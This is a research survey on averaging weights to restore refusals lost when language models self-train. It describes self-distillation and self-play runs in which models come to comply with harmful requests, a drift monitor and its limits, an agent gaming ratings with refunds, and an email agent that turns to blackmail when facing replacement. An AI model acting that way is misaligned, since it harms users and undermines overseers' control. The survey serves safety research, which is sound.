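# Weight interpolation as a limit on safety drift in self-improving language models

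## Self-training, safety drift and weight interpolation

A large language model computes its response to a prompt using numbers called weights; GPT-3, released in 2020, has 175 billion of them. Developers set the weights by training, usually in stages. A pretrained model has learned only to predict text. Further training teaches it to follow instructions and decline harmful requests, and the result is called an aligned model. Since about 2022, researchers have added another stage, called self-improvement or self-training, in which the model learns from material it has largely produced itself. This can raise its scores in mathematics and programming, but it can also weaken the safety behaviour it learned earlier.

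Weight interpolation is a possible remedy that takes little compute. A developer who still has the aligned model from before self-training can average each of its weights with the matching weight in the self-trained model, which gives a third model of the same size without further training. It is not yet clear whether this third model keeps the new skill and recovers the old caution, or whether the caution returns gradually or all at once as the aligned model's share of the average increases.

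### One round of self-improvement

*Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) defines self-improvement as a loop that runs without continuing human annotation and in which each round builds on the output of earlier ones. The definition uses "self" loosely, since it allows outside verifiers and even teacher models as long as the loop is automatic. One motive for self-improvement is that expert-written training data is expensive. Another is that people may have little left to teach a model that already matches them in some field.

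*Superficial Self-Improved Reasoners Benefit from Model Merging* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a self-training round. It starts with mathematics questions whose final answers are known. The model writes several worked solutions to each question, with some randomness so that the solutions differ. The researchers discard the solutions with wrong final answers and train the model on the rest, which makes it more likely to write similar solutions. The updated model then writes the next batch. The model learns from reasoning it wrote itself, although people supplied the questions and answers.

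When no answer key exists, self-training needs another way to select responses. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, use a reward model, a separate network that scores responses. The language model generates *n* responses to each prompt, the highest-scoring one goes into the training set, and training on that set produces the model for the next round. Other loops keep the answer that most samples share, or have the model grade its own work. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that self-grading may amplify the model's existing systematic biases.

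In self-distillation, a model receives a hint or feedback along with the prompt, and is then trained to make the same word-by-word predictions without it. The method involves no selection. Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026), in *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, found that repeated rounds with harmless hints could make safe models comply with more and more harmful requests.

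Most of these filters do not measure safety. Checking that a solution ends in the right number does not test whether the model would still refuse to explain how to build a weapon. The model can therefore become less likely to refuse harmful requests over many rounds of self-training without the filter showing a problem.

### Checkpoints, fine-tuning and adapters

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights at one point in training. Fine-tuning continues training from a checkpoint, generally on a much smaller and narrower dataset than the pretraining dataset. Full fine-tuning may change every weight, so each new version needs as much storage as the original.

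Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids this. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, freeze each original weight matrix W₀ and train only a correction to it, which they write as the product of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + BA

W₀ has *d* rows and *k* columns, B has *d* rows and *r* columns, and A has *r* rows and *k* columns, where *r* is very small. A 12,288 × 12,288 matrix, a size used in GPT-3, holds about 151 million weights. With *r* = 4, its B and A together hold 98,304. In one GPT-3 configuration, the saved file shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. After training, a developer can add BA to W₀ and treat the result as an ordinary model, so its weights can be averaged with those of other models.

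Many merging experiments use LoRA, whereas self-improvement may update all the weights, often by reinforcement learning (training on a reward rather than on example answers). *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), a review, reports that LoRA performs comparably to full updates in reinforcement learning. This is weak evidence that the merging results will carry over to self-improvement, because two methods can reach the same task score but damage safety by different amounts.

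### Refusals, safety drift and how to measure it

Refusal training is fine-tuning that teaches a model to decline harmful requests, either from examples of refusals or from a reward that prefers them. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari, 2026) describes refusal as largely shaped by this fine-tuning. One of the models it studies, RealSafe-R1-7B, had safety training on only about 15,000 examples, of which about 10,000 were plain harmful queries and 5,000 were jailbreaks, prompts that try to trick a model out of refusing. The paper also stresses the problem of over-refusal, in which a model turns down harmless requests that merely look suspicious, so a merge does very little to restore safety if the resulting model refuses everything.

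Safety drift is the gradual loss of such behaviour during further training. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) uses the term specifically for the effect of self-training. In *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026), refusal rates in models from three families fell from 96–99% to roughly 70–75% over 500 steps of self-training.

The usual yardstick in merging work is the attack success rate (ASR):

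ASR = harmful answers ÷ harmful requests

*Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (Farn, Su and colleagues, 2024) measures safety by attack success rate (ASR), where lower is safer. It takes its requests from two public collections, AdvBench and HEx-PHI, and uses the WildGuard classifier to label answers as harmful or not. The requests contain no jailbreaks, so the ASR measures how a model responds to direct requests, not how well it resists a determined attacker.

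Self-training papers more often report a refusal rate or a compliance rate. Abdel Sadek and colleagues, for example, report the compliance rate on the 440 requests in SORRY-Bench. These rates do not convert exactly into ASR, because a model can answer a harmful request with something vague and useless, which is neither a refusal nor a successful attack.

Small tests can also show safety drift where there is none. *Phantom Gains* (2026) describes a probe of ten prompts on which the refusal rate appeared to fall by ten points during self-training. A larger probe, with 50 requests sampled four times each, still gave inconsistent results. Three runs on the same stored checkpoints showed changes of −1.5, −11.5 and −0.5 points, and only the −11.5-point change was statistically significant. The paper concludes that any real change was smaller than about eleven points. Some published drifts are far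 larger than that, but if a merge appears to restore five points of refusal on a short list of prompts, the difference may be noise.

### Interpolation in a model with two weights

Interpolation needs two models of the same design. One is the trained checkpoint. The other is the anchor, the model towards which the average pulls it. With θ standing for the full list of weights, the formula is

θ(λ) = (1 − λ) θ_anchor + λ θ_trained

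The interpolation weight λ is the trained checkpoint's share of the merged weights, so λ = 0 gives the anchor and λ = 1 gives the trained checkpoint. Averaging two models with unrelated histories would usually produce a model that doesn't work, because the same internal feature can be in different places in each. In their survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, Song and Zheng (2026) call a shared pretrained starting point the most important condition for merging to work. A self-trained model and its own starting model meet that condition.

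Suppose a toy model has two weights and outputs their product. The anchor has weights (1, 2) and the trained checkpoint has weights (3, 1). The model refuses a particular harmful request as long as its output is below 2.5.

| λ | Weights | Output | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 2) | 2 | refuses |
| 0.1 | (1.2, 1.9) | 2.28 | refuses |
| 0.2 | (1.4, 1.8) | 2.52 | complies |
| 0.5 | (2, 1.5) | 3 | complies |
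| 1 | (3, 1) | 3 | complies |

The output does not change linearly with the weights, and by the halfway point it has already reached the trained checkpoint's value. The refusal disappears between λ = 0.1 and λ = 0.2, when the anchor still makes up more than four-fifths of the mix.

A safety benchmark contains many requests, and in the toy model each has its own tipping point. ASR changes gradually with λ if the tipping points are spread along the path, and jumps if they are close together. Both are possible, but we can't tell from the toy model which happens in a real network.

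The same operation has another common description. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, define a task vector as the weights after fine-tuning minus the weights before it. In the toy it is (3, 1) − (1, 2) = (2, −1). Writing τ for this difference and rearranging the interpolation formula gives

θ(λ) = θ_anchor + λ (θ_trained − θ_anchor) = θ_anchor + λτ

So interpolating with the starting model is the same as keeping all of the starting model and adding a fraction λ of what training changed. For a model trained with LoRA the change is BA, and the merge is W₀ + λBA. (The factor has to multiply the product once; scaling both B and A by λ would shrink the change by λ².)

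### The two meanings of "base"

The identity holds only if the anchor is the model from which training began, and papers use "base" for different models. Farn and colleagues write θ_base for the aligned model. In *CSULoRA* (2026), a method for repairing LoRA updates, the base is the checkpoint from before alignment. Yuan and colleagues use "base model" for whatever their loop starts from. They start from two instruction-trained Qwen2.5 "Instruct" models and from Llama2-7B, which they list without the "chat" label of its safety-trained version. Their α is the anchor's share, so λ = 1 − α, and the two are equal at their setting of 0.5.

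The choice of anchor decides which way the merge pulls. Write P for the pretrained model, A for the aligned model made from it, and T for the model after self-training. Averaging T towards A gives

A + λ(T − A)

which leaves the alignment training whole and shrinks only the self-training. Averaging T towards P gives

P + λ(A − P) + λ(T − A)

which shrinks both. The safety training, A − P, fades at the same rate as the update that threatened it.

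Some researchers deliberately merge aligned models back towards earlier versions. Lin and colleagues average a model with its version from before reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common form of alignment training. This recovers lost skills such as translation and reading comprehension but somewhat lowers alignment reward. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, average aligned models with pretrained ones to reduce overconfidence, and found that this lowered scores on ToxiGen, a test of toxic text where higher scores are safer. The aligned Gemma-3-12B scored 86.4 and the pretrained version 43.2. A mix with only 10% pretrained weight scored 58.2, about two-thirds of the way down to the pretrained score. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the same proportion lowered the score from 82.8 to 58.1, slightly below the pretrained model's 60.3.

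They argue that no such merge can be less safe than the pretrained model, which anyone can download anyway. But all nine of their Qwen mixes scored slightly below the pretrained model on ToxiGen, though gaps of one to three points may be noise. ToxiGen does not test refusals, so these scores are a reason for caution about pretrained anchors but do not predict ASR.

### How much skill survives, and how much safety returns

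For a self-trained model and an aligned anchor, the general question comes down to two fractions. Let C(λ) be the score on the skill that self-training was meant to improve. The share of the gain that survives is

G(λ) = [C(λ) − C(0)] ÷ [C(1) − C(0)]

and the share of the lost safety that returns is

R(λ) = [ASR(1) − ASR(λ)] ÷ [ASR(1) − ASR(0)]

Suppose, with invented numbers, that self-training raises accuracy from 50% to 60% and ASR from 4% to 24%, and that the halfway mix scores 58% and 8%. Then G and R are both 0.8. If skill and safety both changed linearly along the path, G would equal λ and R would equal 1 − λ, so their sum would always be 1 and averaging would only trade skill for safety. Averaging does better than that when the sum exceeds 1, as it does in this example.

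The fraction R means little when the drift is no larger than the noise in the test. The fraction G can exceed 1 because a merged model sometimes outscores both of the models it combines. A developer can also use an earlier checkpoint from the same run without further training, so a merge ought to beat early stopping as well as the final model. Lin and colleagues included early stopping in their comparison and found that averaging gave a better trade-off than nearly every alternative, but their trade-off was between alignment reward and forgotten skills.

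No published experiment appears to report both fractions for a self-trained model. Self-training studies such as that of Abdel Sadek and colleagues measure safety before and after training, but not in models interpolated between the two. Farn and colleagues measure skill and ASR at a range of λ, but they fine-tuned their models in a single round on existing datasets of reasoning, medical dialogue, code and tool use. Related work includes experiments with "model soups", which average several fine-tuned models, and maps of the "safety basin", a region around an aligned model where measured safety hardly changes.

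Yuan and colleagues come closest to the full setting, since they merge with the original model, a fixed anchor, in every round of a self-improvement loop. *Pangu Embedded* (2025) instead describes a moving anchor, where merging between rounds ties the model to what it learned in earlier ones. If the model already refuses fewer harmful requests after those earlier rounds, a moving anchor may carry that loss forward. Yuan and colleagues tested their merged models on mathematics, but not on whether they still refused harmful requests.

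## Self-training runs in which safety declined

How much safety a merge would have to restore depends on the kind of self-training. In published runs, the loss ranges from too small to measure to nearly all of a model's refusals. The largest loss occurred in self-distillation runs by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, who in October 2026 called the models' growing compliance with harmful requests "progressive misalignment".

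### Training a model on its own refusals

In recursive self-distillation, a single model serves as both the teacher, which receives a prompt x with some extra text f, and the student, which receives x alone. Both assign probabilities to the next token of an answer, a token being a word or part of one. Write qₜ for the teacher's probabilities at the t-th token and pₜ for the student's. The researchers use two losses:

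off-policy (the teacher writes the answer): L = E[ Σₜ KL(qₜ ‖ pₜ) ]

on-policy (the student writes the answer): L = E[ Σₜ KL(pₜ ‖ qₜ) ]

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they move apart. E is the average over answers. Each training step holds the teacher's probabilities constant and changes the weights to bring the student's probabilities closer to them. Both teacher and student then use the new weights for the next prompt, which makes the procedure recursive.

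The main training set has only 20 prompts, which the researchers generated with GPT 5.6 Sol. They cover weapons, violence, crime, hacking and self-harm, and two are simple jailbreaks. The models, Phi-4 14B and Qwen3 14B, responded to every prompt with either a refusal or an answer the researchers count as safe. Qwen3 nearly always refused in a sentence or two. Phi-4 more often changed the subject, for example by answering a question about stealing with advice on protecting one's belongings. Counting all 20 of Phi-4's answers as safe is slightly generous, because its answer about improvised weapons opens with a refusal but then discusses household objects that could serve for self-defence.

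The extra text f was one of three fixed cues. "Excellent" and "I like Owls" are harmless, and the researchers checked that neither works as a jailbreak. Adding either one to harmful prompts left the original models' compliance unchanged or lowered it. The third cue, "Do not help with my request", was a control that should strengthen refusal.

After off-policy training with "Excellent", compliance on SORRY-Bench rose from 26% to 94% for Phi-4 and from 31% to 97% for Qwen3. With "I like Owls", it reached 89% for Phi-4. Compliance rose less after on-policy training, to 47–57% with "Excellent" and 73% for Qwen3 with "I like Owls". The control cue lowered compliance or left it about the same. None of the SORRY-Bench questions were among the 20 training prompts, so the change had spread well beyond those prompts. Results on StrongREJECT, a second benchmark that scores how harmful an answer is,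 showed the same pattern.

These figures are peaks, taken from the stage of training with the worst safety on a separate set of questions, after the researchers excluded every stage at which more than 5% of answers were gibberish. In the off-policy runs with "Excellent", that stage came after four passes through the 20 prompts for Phi-4 and six for Qwen3, or 80 and 120 updates. Longer training eventually produced degenerate answers that merely echoed the feedback. A developer who tested refusals at every pass could have stopped much earlier.

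Scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and IFEval, a test of following instructions, did not fall, so a developer who tested only skills would not have noticed the loss of safety. Because the training did not aim to improve these skills either, the runs contain a large safety loss but no intended gain in skill. Researchers could use a merge to measure R, the fraction of lost safety that returns, but not G, which requires such a gain.

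The researchers also replaced the fixed cue with feedback from a simulated user, played by the smaller Qwen3 8B. One persona was an enthusiastic learner and the other valued practical usefulness. Both were told to accept refusals, and they praised refusals early in training. Qwen3 14B's compliance still rose from 31% to as much as 64% off-policy and 55% on-policy. In the on-policy version, the persona had to react positively to any answer, including a harmful one. Simulated feedback is closer than a fixed cue to how a product might learn from satisfied users, but it is still far from feedback from real users, who would complain about some answers.

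### Why refusals might unravel

Two control experiments narrow down the cause. In one, the researchers fine-tuned the models directly on the teacher's first safe answers to the 20 prompts. In the other, they ran off-policy self-distillation but kept the original model as the teacher throughout. Neither made the models more compliant. Training on self-written refusals is therefore not enough to cause the damage. It depends on the teacher changing along with the student.

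They hypothesize that the cue slightly changes the teacher's probabilities for the opening tokens of an answer, the student learns this change, and the next teacher adds its own shift to it. As evidence, they measured how far Qwen3's predictions had moved from its original ones at each position in an answer. The gap grew during training and was concentrated in the first few tokens.

This fits an earlier idea called shallow safety alignment. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) argued in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a model's answers. A model trained this way learns to open with an apology but learns much less about stopping once it has started a harmful answer, so anything that disturbs the opening can undo the refusal.

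An example with made-up numbers shows how the amplification could work. Suppose a model opens its answer to a harmful request with a compliant phrase 1% of the time, and the cue multiplies the odds of such an opening by 1.65. With a frozen teacher, the student ends at 1.6% and stays there. If each student becomes the next teacher, the odds grow by the same factor every round, but the probability rises most in the middle rounds, reaching 11% after five rounds, 60% after ten and 95% after fifteen.

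The calculation assumes that the cue always pushes towards compliance, but at the start, adding "Excellent" to the prompt left compliance unchanged or reduced it. The hypothesis explains how a shift could grow but not why it ends up being towards compliance, and the researchers present it as a first idea that needs more investigation.

### Harmless prompts and larger models

Most self-improvement uses ordinary tasks, so it matters whether harmful training prompts are necessary for misalignment. Abdel Sadek and colleagues report that recursive self-distillation on randomly generated harmless prompts did not cause it, but this result comes from preliminary exploration and they give no numbers.

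They then searched for harmless prompts that do cause it. For a set of harmful requests, they took compliant answers from an already misaligned model and safe answers from the original one. They defined a quantity J as the average log-probability per token of the compliant answers minus that of the safe ones, so a higher J means a stronger preference for complying. For each harmless prompt they calculated the weight change Δθ that one training step would produce, and scored the prompt by

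s = ∇J · Δθ

which estimates how much that step would raise J. They trained on the prompts with the highest scores and repeated the selection as the model changed. The table gives SORRY-Bench compliance after this training, together with two other mixtures. All of these runs used "Excellent" as the cue.

| Training prompts | Phi-4, off-policy | Phi-4, on-policy | Qwen3, off-policy | Qwen3, on-policy |
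|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 26% | 26% | 31% | 31% |
| Harmless, highest scores | 70% | 70% | 83% | 53% |
| Harmless, lowest scores | 55% | 47% | 28% | 23% |
| 5 harmful and 15 random harmless | 90% | 75% | 72% | 14% |

The first of these experiments shows that harmless prompts can be enough to reduce safety, but not how often this would happen by accident, because a misaligned model guided the search. The answers were also less dangerous than the compliance rates suggest. Qwen3's off-policy run reached 83% compliance but scored only 24% on StrongREJECT.

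The results for the lowest-scoring prompts are more worrying for ordinary training. The researchers tested these prompts as a possible safeguard. They worked for Qwen3, but Phi-4's compliance roughly doubled, even though these should have been the safest prompts available. This is hard to reconcile with the remark that random harmless prompts do no damage, unless the remark holds only for some models. Mixing in random harmless prompts did not reliably protect either model. In three of the four cases, five harmful prompts out of 20 were enough to cause a large rise in compliance.

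Across six Qwen3 models from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters, off-policy training with "Excellent" did more damage to larger models. The smallest became slightly safer, while the largest became less safe, with its scores rising by 64 points on SORRY-Bench and 65 on StrongREJECT. The researchers suggest that larger models respond more strongly to text in their prompts, so the cue shifts their predictions further. The 14B model's SORRY-Bench score rose by 66 points, which left little room for a larger increase. Results from small models may still understate the damage a merge would have to undo in a large one.

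### Self-play on coding and computer tasks

Abdel Sadek and colleagues leave open whether self-distillation aimed at a useful skill, such as coding, would also reduce safety. The closest evidence comes from other training methods. *Your Agent May Misevolve* calls harmful behaviour that emerges while an AI agent improves itself "misevolution". Part of the paper compares publicly available models before and after self-training.

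Four of these models came from Absolute-Zero, a method in which one model sets coding problems and then solves them. A Python interpreter checks the solutions, and reinforcement learning rewards both correct answers and problems of a useful difficulty. The table shows scores on four safety tests before and after self-training, and higher scores are safer. The first three scores are the share of harmful requests that did not get a harmful answer, and the last is the share of requests for malicious code that the model refused.

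| Starting model | HarmBench | HEx-PHI | SALAD-Bench | RedCode-Gen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B Base | 64.0 → 59.5% | 59.0 → 56.3% | 75.4 → 69.2% | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-14B Base | 64.8 → 57.0% | 70.3 → 58.7% | 78.2 → 70.8% | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-7B Coder | 70.5 → 63.5% | 70.0 → 59.3% | 82.1 → 72.7% | 31.3 → 0.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B Coder | 66.5 → 60.8% | 55.3 → 45.0% | 73.4 → 67.7% | 32.5 → 5.0% |

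Some of these drops are small enough to be chance. The 7B Base model's drop on HEx-PHI, for example, amounts to eight answers out of 300. The drops on SALAD-Bench are harder to attribute to chance, because it has more than 21,000 requests and every model lost between 5.7 and 9.4 points. The steepest fall was on RedCode-Gen, where the 7B Coder model went from refusing 50 of 160 requests to refusing one. Those requests are the most similar to the training tasks, and a model that has learned to answer every coding problem may also answer malicious ones.

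Unlike the self-distillation runs, these brought real gains. The 7B Coder model's accuracy on MATH500, a set of harder mathematics problems, rose from 54.0% to 72.6%. A merging experiment on this pair of models could therefore measure both fractions, G and R. But its anchor would be weak, because the Base models are only pretrained and the paper lists the other two as "Coder", without the "Instruct" label of Qwen's instruction-trained models. Even a merge that fully restored the 7B Base model's starting behaviour would leave it answering about a third of HarmBench's requests harmfully.

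*Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* fills part of this gap, because its three models had instruction and safety training before self-training began. It used Absolute-Zero and a second method, EVOL-RL, in which a model practises mathematical reasoning on problems it has generated. The refusal rate fell by 15–20 points in the first 200 of 500 steps, then levelled off. The models are small, with 1 billion to 4 billion parameters.

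*Your Agent May Misevolve* also tracked safety during training, running Absolute-Zero for 200 steps on the two 7B models and testing each on HarmBench every ten steps. The safe rate declined steadily with no sign of a sudden collapse, although the plotted curves are smoothed and could hide a small jump. This is only weak evidence about how safety changes when weights are interpolated. Training can follow a curved path between the initial and final weights, while interpolation follows a straight line, so safety could fall gradually along one and abruptly along the other.

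Two further cases involve agents. AgentGen generates environments and planning tasks and trains a model on them. A 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 Instruct model became less safe after this training. SEAgent learns to operate a computer by practising tasks of increasing difficulty. On 140 risky computer tasks, the share in which it completed the unsafe action rose from 39.5% to 55.3% overall, and from 18.2% to 71.4% for phishing websites. These figures partly measure skill, because a more skilful agent will complete more tasks of every kind, including harmful ones. But the agent also intended unsafe actions more often in most categories, and it carried out harmful instructions it had previously refused.

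Self-training caused no measurable drop in safety in *Phantom Gains*, where any loss was below about eleven points. The training lasted three rounds of 256 problems each and trained a LoRA correction on Qwen3-8B. Several of the Absolute-Zero losses are also smaller than eleven points, so the two sets of results are compatible. A much larger safety test would be needed to tell whether short LoRA runs do less damage or the same amount.

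### What the training method contributes

The researchers examined the problems and solutions that Absolute-Zero generated as training data and found ordinary coding tasks with no explicitly harmful content, so the data didn't obviously explain the decline in safety. To see what reinforcement learning contributed, they started again from the 7B Coder model and instead used supervised fine-tuning on all the correctly solved problems. The safe rate was 52.25%, compared with 63.5% for self-play reinforcement learning. The 63.5% figure matches the HarmBench result for this model, which started at 70.5%.

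They suggest from this that optimisation pressure may be a root cause of the decline. The ablation is too coarse to establish that, because it swaps one training objective for another without controlling how far each moves the weights, and they report one model for each method. It does show that training on harmless, correct, self-written data can lower a model's safety score by 18 points.

Plain fine-tuning on self-written answers had done no harm in the experiment with the frozen refusals, probably because refusals are examples of the safety behaviour and code solutions are not. The comparison between supervised training and self-play also matters for the merging literature, much of which uses supervised fine-tuning. If supervised training generally reduces safety more than self-play does, merging experiments may be repairing a larger loss than self-improvement by reinforcement learning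 would cause.

A merge can be compared with one attempted repair. The researchers took the self-trained 7B Base model and trained it further on 1,000 pairs of safer and less safe answers, using direct preference optimisation, a method that makes a model favour one answer of each pair. The HarmBench safe rate rose from 59.5% to 62.75%, against 64.0% before self-training, so the repair recovered about 0.72 of the loss (R). The remaining gap is five answers on a test of 400 requests, though the researchers describe the repair as insufficient. Its main disadvantage is that it needs outside safety data and more training. Teaching refusals also risks over-refusal, which *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) found in agents given experience of refusals, although they behaved less unsafely.

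Merging weights cannot reverse a safety decline caused by an agent's memory. *Your Agent May Misevolve* describes a coding agent, built on the 480-billion-parameter Qwen3-Coder, that stored lessons from past work in a text memory. Its weights never changed, yet its refusal rate on malicious-code requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. In another memory experiment, a simulated customer-service agent behaved steadily for about 50 rounds and then suddenly became unsafe. It had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and begun treating refunds as the way to earn good ratings. A system that improves both its weights and its memory could therefore keep drifting after a successful merge.

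### Drift measures that leave out refusals

A developer might prefer to watch for drift and stop in time. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, propose a monitor for this purpose. Their Goal Drift Index compares a model's current answers with its original ones in four ways:

GDI = 0.38 Δ_semantic + 0.29 Δ_distributional + 0.21 Δ_structural + 0.12 Δ_lexical

The semantic term is (1 − cosine similarity) ÷ 2, calculated from vectors that represent the meaning of each answer. The distributional term measures how far recent answers have moved as a group. The structural term compares features such as length, line count and code blocks, and the lexical term compares word frequencies. The researchers fitted the four weights to human judgements of drift on a small calibration set. The process stops if the index passes 0.44, if an answer breaks every constraint on an explicit list, or if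 the risk of losing earlier gains becomes too high.

A test of the monitor with Qwen3-8B covered 189 tasks. Average quality rose from 0.672 to 0.795 in coding and from 0.689 to 0.805 in mathematics, with no constraint violations. On questions that test truthfulness, average quality rose only from 0.678 to 0.704, and there were 170 violations, 91 of them fabrications. The average index stayed between 0.32 and 0.35.

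These results bear only loosely on safety drift. The loop improves answers by writing a new prompt for each cycle, and the paper describes no weight training and no tests with harmful requests. The drift index does not measure harm either. It counts correcting a faulty program as drift, just as it would count turning a refusal into compliance. The researchers did not run the loop without the monitor, so the monitor may not be the reason drift was modest. The paper also gives two incompatible figures for how many tasks converged, 27.5% and 91.5%.

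Sahoo and colleagues measure drift from the original model, not from the previous cycle, so many small changes cannot add up unnoticed. This choice is still useful for self-training, because a developer who compared each round's refusals only with those of the round before could miss a slow decline. A moving anchor may carry such a decline forward for the same reason.

### Self-training aimed at safety

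Self-training can also make a model safer. *SIGMA* (Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues, 2026) starts with a Model Spec, which is a written description of how a model should behave, and a short list of topics and threats. The model, Qwen 3.6-27B, uses these to write pairs of difficult situations that differ in one decisive fact, such as whether an agent has permission to act, and a marking scheme for each. It then checks the tasks against the spec and rejects those it finds too easy. This produced 14,274 training prompts.

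In the supervised version, the model is shown the spec and writes 16 answers to each prompt. It grades the answers, and the researchers train it on the best one that fully satisfies the spec. A second version uses reinforcement learning, and the reward is the marking-scheme score multiplied by the spec score.

After supervised training, the score on AgentHarm, which measures how far a model carries out harmful requests using software tools, fell from 22.6 to 14.8, while performance on matching harmless tasks stayed the same. In a test where an email agent faces replacement and can resort to acts such as blackmail, the misconduct rate fell from 79.1% to 3.8%. Reinforcement learning gave similar results on AgentHarm and a misconduct rate of 9.0% on the email test. Over-refusal stayed around 1%. Other skills declined slightly, with accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions,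 falling from 85.2% to 82.0% after supervised training.

The outcome depended heavily on what the model rewarded itself for. Training on the spec score alone raised the AgentHarm score to 26.7, worse than before training. Training on the marking schemes alone reduced harm on AgentHarm but was ineffective on the email test. The improvement also relied on the model reasoning before it acted. With reasoning switched off for both models, the supervised version's misconduct rate on the email test was 38.4%, still well below the original model's 84.0%.

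So training on a model's own output doesn't inevitably erode its safety. It can even strengthen refusals if the loop selects for good conduct, though selecting for correct code leaves them unprotected. But SIGMA ran for only one round, and its supervised version learned from answers written by the original model, in that respect resembling the frozen-teacher control, which was also harmless. Zhang and colleagues leave repeated rounds to future work. In the self-distillation runs, repeated rounds with a teacher that changed along with its student turned harmless feedback into misalignment.

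## Early experiments with averaged weights

Averaging is an old technique in convex optimisation, where any point between two good solutions is at least as good as the worse of them. This is not guaranteed for neural networks, so researchers first had to find out when interpolating between the weights of two trained networks produces a working model. They did this mostly with image classifiers, years before anyone tried to restore refusals by interpolating weights.

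### Linear mode connectivity

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, trained an image classifier for a while, made two copies and finished training each copy with the data in a different random order. They then measured the error rate E of the models on the line between the copies. The error barrier is the highest error on that line minus the average error of the two copies:

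barrier = max E(θ(λ)) − ½ [E(θ(0)) + E(θ(1))]

Two networks are linearly mode connected if the barrier is close to zero, which in these experiments meant below two percentage points.

When the researchers made the copies before any training, interpolating between their weights raised error to the level of random guessing for every network but the smallest. This rise disappeared when they copied ResNet-20 after 3% of its training, or the larger ResNet-50 after 20%. The result was the same in two of the smaller networks when they let the late copies train for as long as a full run, so the rise disappeared because of the shared early training rather than the shorter time apart.

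Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, found that fine-tuning has a similar effect. They took a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and fine-tuned it twice on each of several new datasets, including sketches and chest X-rays. There was no barrier between the two fine-tuned models, but there was one between networks trained from random weights, even when both runs began with the same random weights. The networks trained from random weights also ended up further apart. On one set of photographs, the distance between two of them was 815, compared with 193 for two fine-tuned networks.

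Swapping two of a network's hidden units, along with their connections, reorders its weights without changing its output, so separately trained networks can hold the same feature in different units. Song and Zheng explain that fine-tuning from shared weights keeps each unit in the role it acquired during pretraining.

Later work has qualified both findings. For text classification, *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) found that models fine-tuned from one pretrained model can end up in a few separate low-error regions, or basins, instead of a single one. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) reports that rearranging one Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to match another can reduce or remove the barrier between separately trained networks. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) still gives shared early training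 or such a rearrangement as the usual requirement for a low-error path between models. Developers of language models now rely on these paths. *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (2026) uses them to justify mixing an "Instruct" model with a "Thinking" model.

Connectivity between two models is not enough for averaging to restore safety. Song and Zheng measure the barrier from the worse of the two endpoints, not from their average, so the absence of a barrier means only that no mix is worse than the worse endpoint. Suppose an aligned model has an ASR of 4% and its self-trained version 24%. If every mix containing any of the self-trained model also had an ASR of 24%, the barrier would be zero, but averaging would restore nothing. Most experiments have also checked for barriers in task accuracy, not in refusals.

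### Model soups

Fine-tuning usually involves many trial runs with different settings, after which the developer keeps the best model and discards the rest. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Model soups*, made use of the discarded models by averaging them. A uniform soup is the plain average of all the models. A greedy soup is more selective:

1. Sort the models by their accuracy on validation data, which is kept apart from the training and test data.
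2. Start with the most accurate model.
3. Add the next model to the average, and keep it only if validation accuracy does not fall.
4. Continue until every model has had a turn.

The main test used 72 fine-tuned versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. On ImageNet, the best single version scored 80.38%, the uniform soup, which averaged all 72, scored 79.97%, and the greedy soup, which kept five, scored 81.03%. On five sets of more unusual images, the uniform soup did best with 51.45%, compared with 50.75% for the greedy soup and 47.83% for the best single version. A greedy soup of 14 versions of a much larger model, ViT-G, scored 90.94% on ImageNet, beating the previous record of 90.88%.

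Gains on four text classification tasks were smaller, between 0 and 1.4 points. Averaging also worked badly for models fine-tuned at high learning rates, which move the weights further at each training step. These models were far from their starting point, and some had barriers between them.

Model soups have worked well enough to become common practice. *Practical Guidelines for Model Merging in LLMs Pre-Training* (Curci, Simonazzi et al., 2026) cites several recent language models, including Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, whose developers report merging checkpoints. But a greedy soup that tests only accuracy can still include a model that has stopped refusing harmful requests.

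### WiSE-FT and unusual images

These soups combined only fine-tuned models. Six months earlier, several of the same researchers had averaged a fine-tuned model with its own starting model, which is the operation proposed for safety drift. In *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) worked with CLIP, which can recognize familiar objects in unusual images, such as sketches and sculptures, without any fine-tuning. Fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet makes it better at ordinary photographs but worse at the unusual images. To fix this, their method, WiSE-FT, interpolates between the fine-tuned model and the original CLIP, which serves as the anchor.

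| Model | ImageNet | Average on five sets of changed images |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP (λ = 0) | 76.6% | 73.4% |
| Halfway mix (λ = 0.5) | 86.8% | 76.9% |
| Fine-tuned CLIP (λ = 1) | 86.2% | 68.6% |

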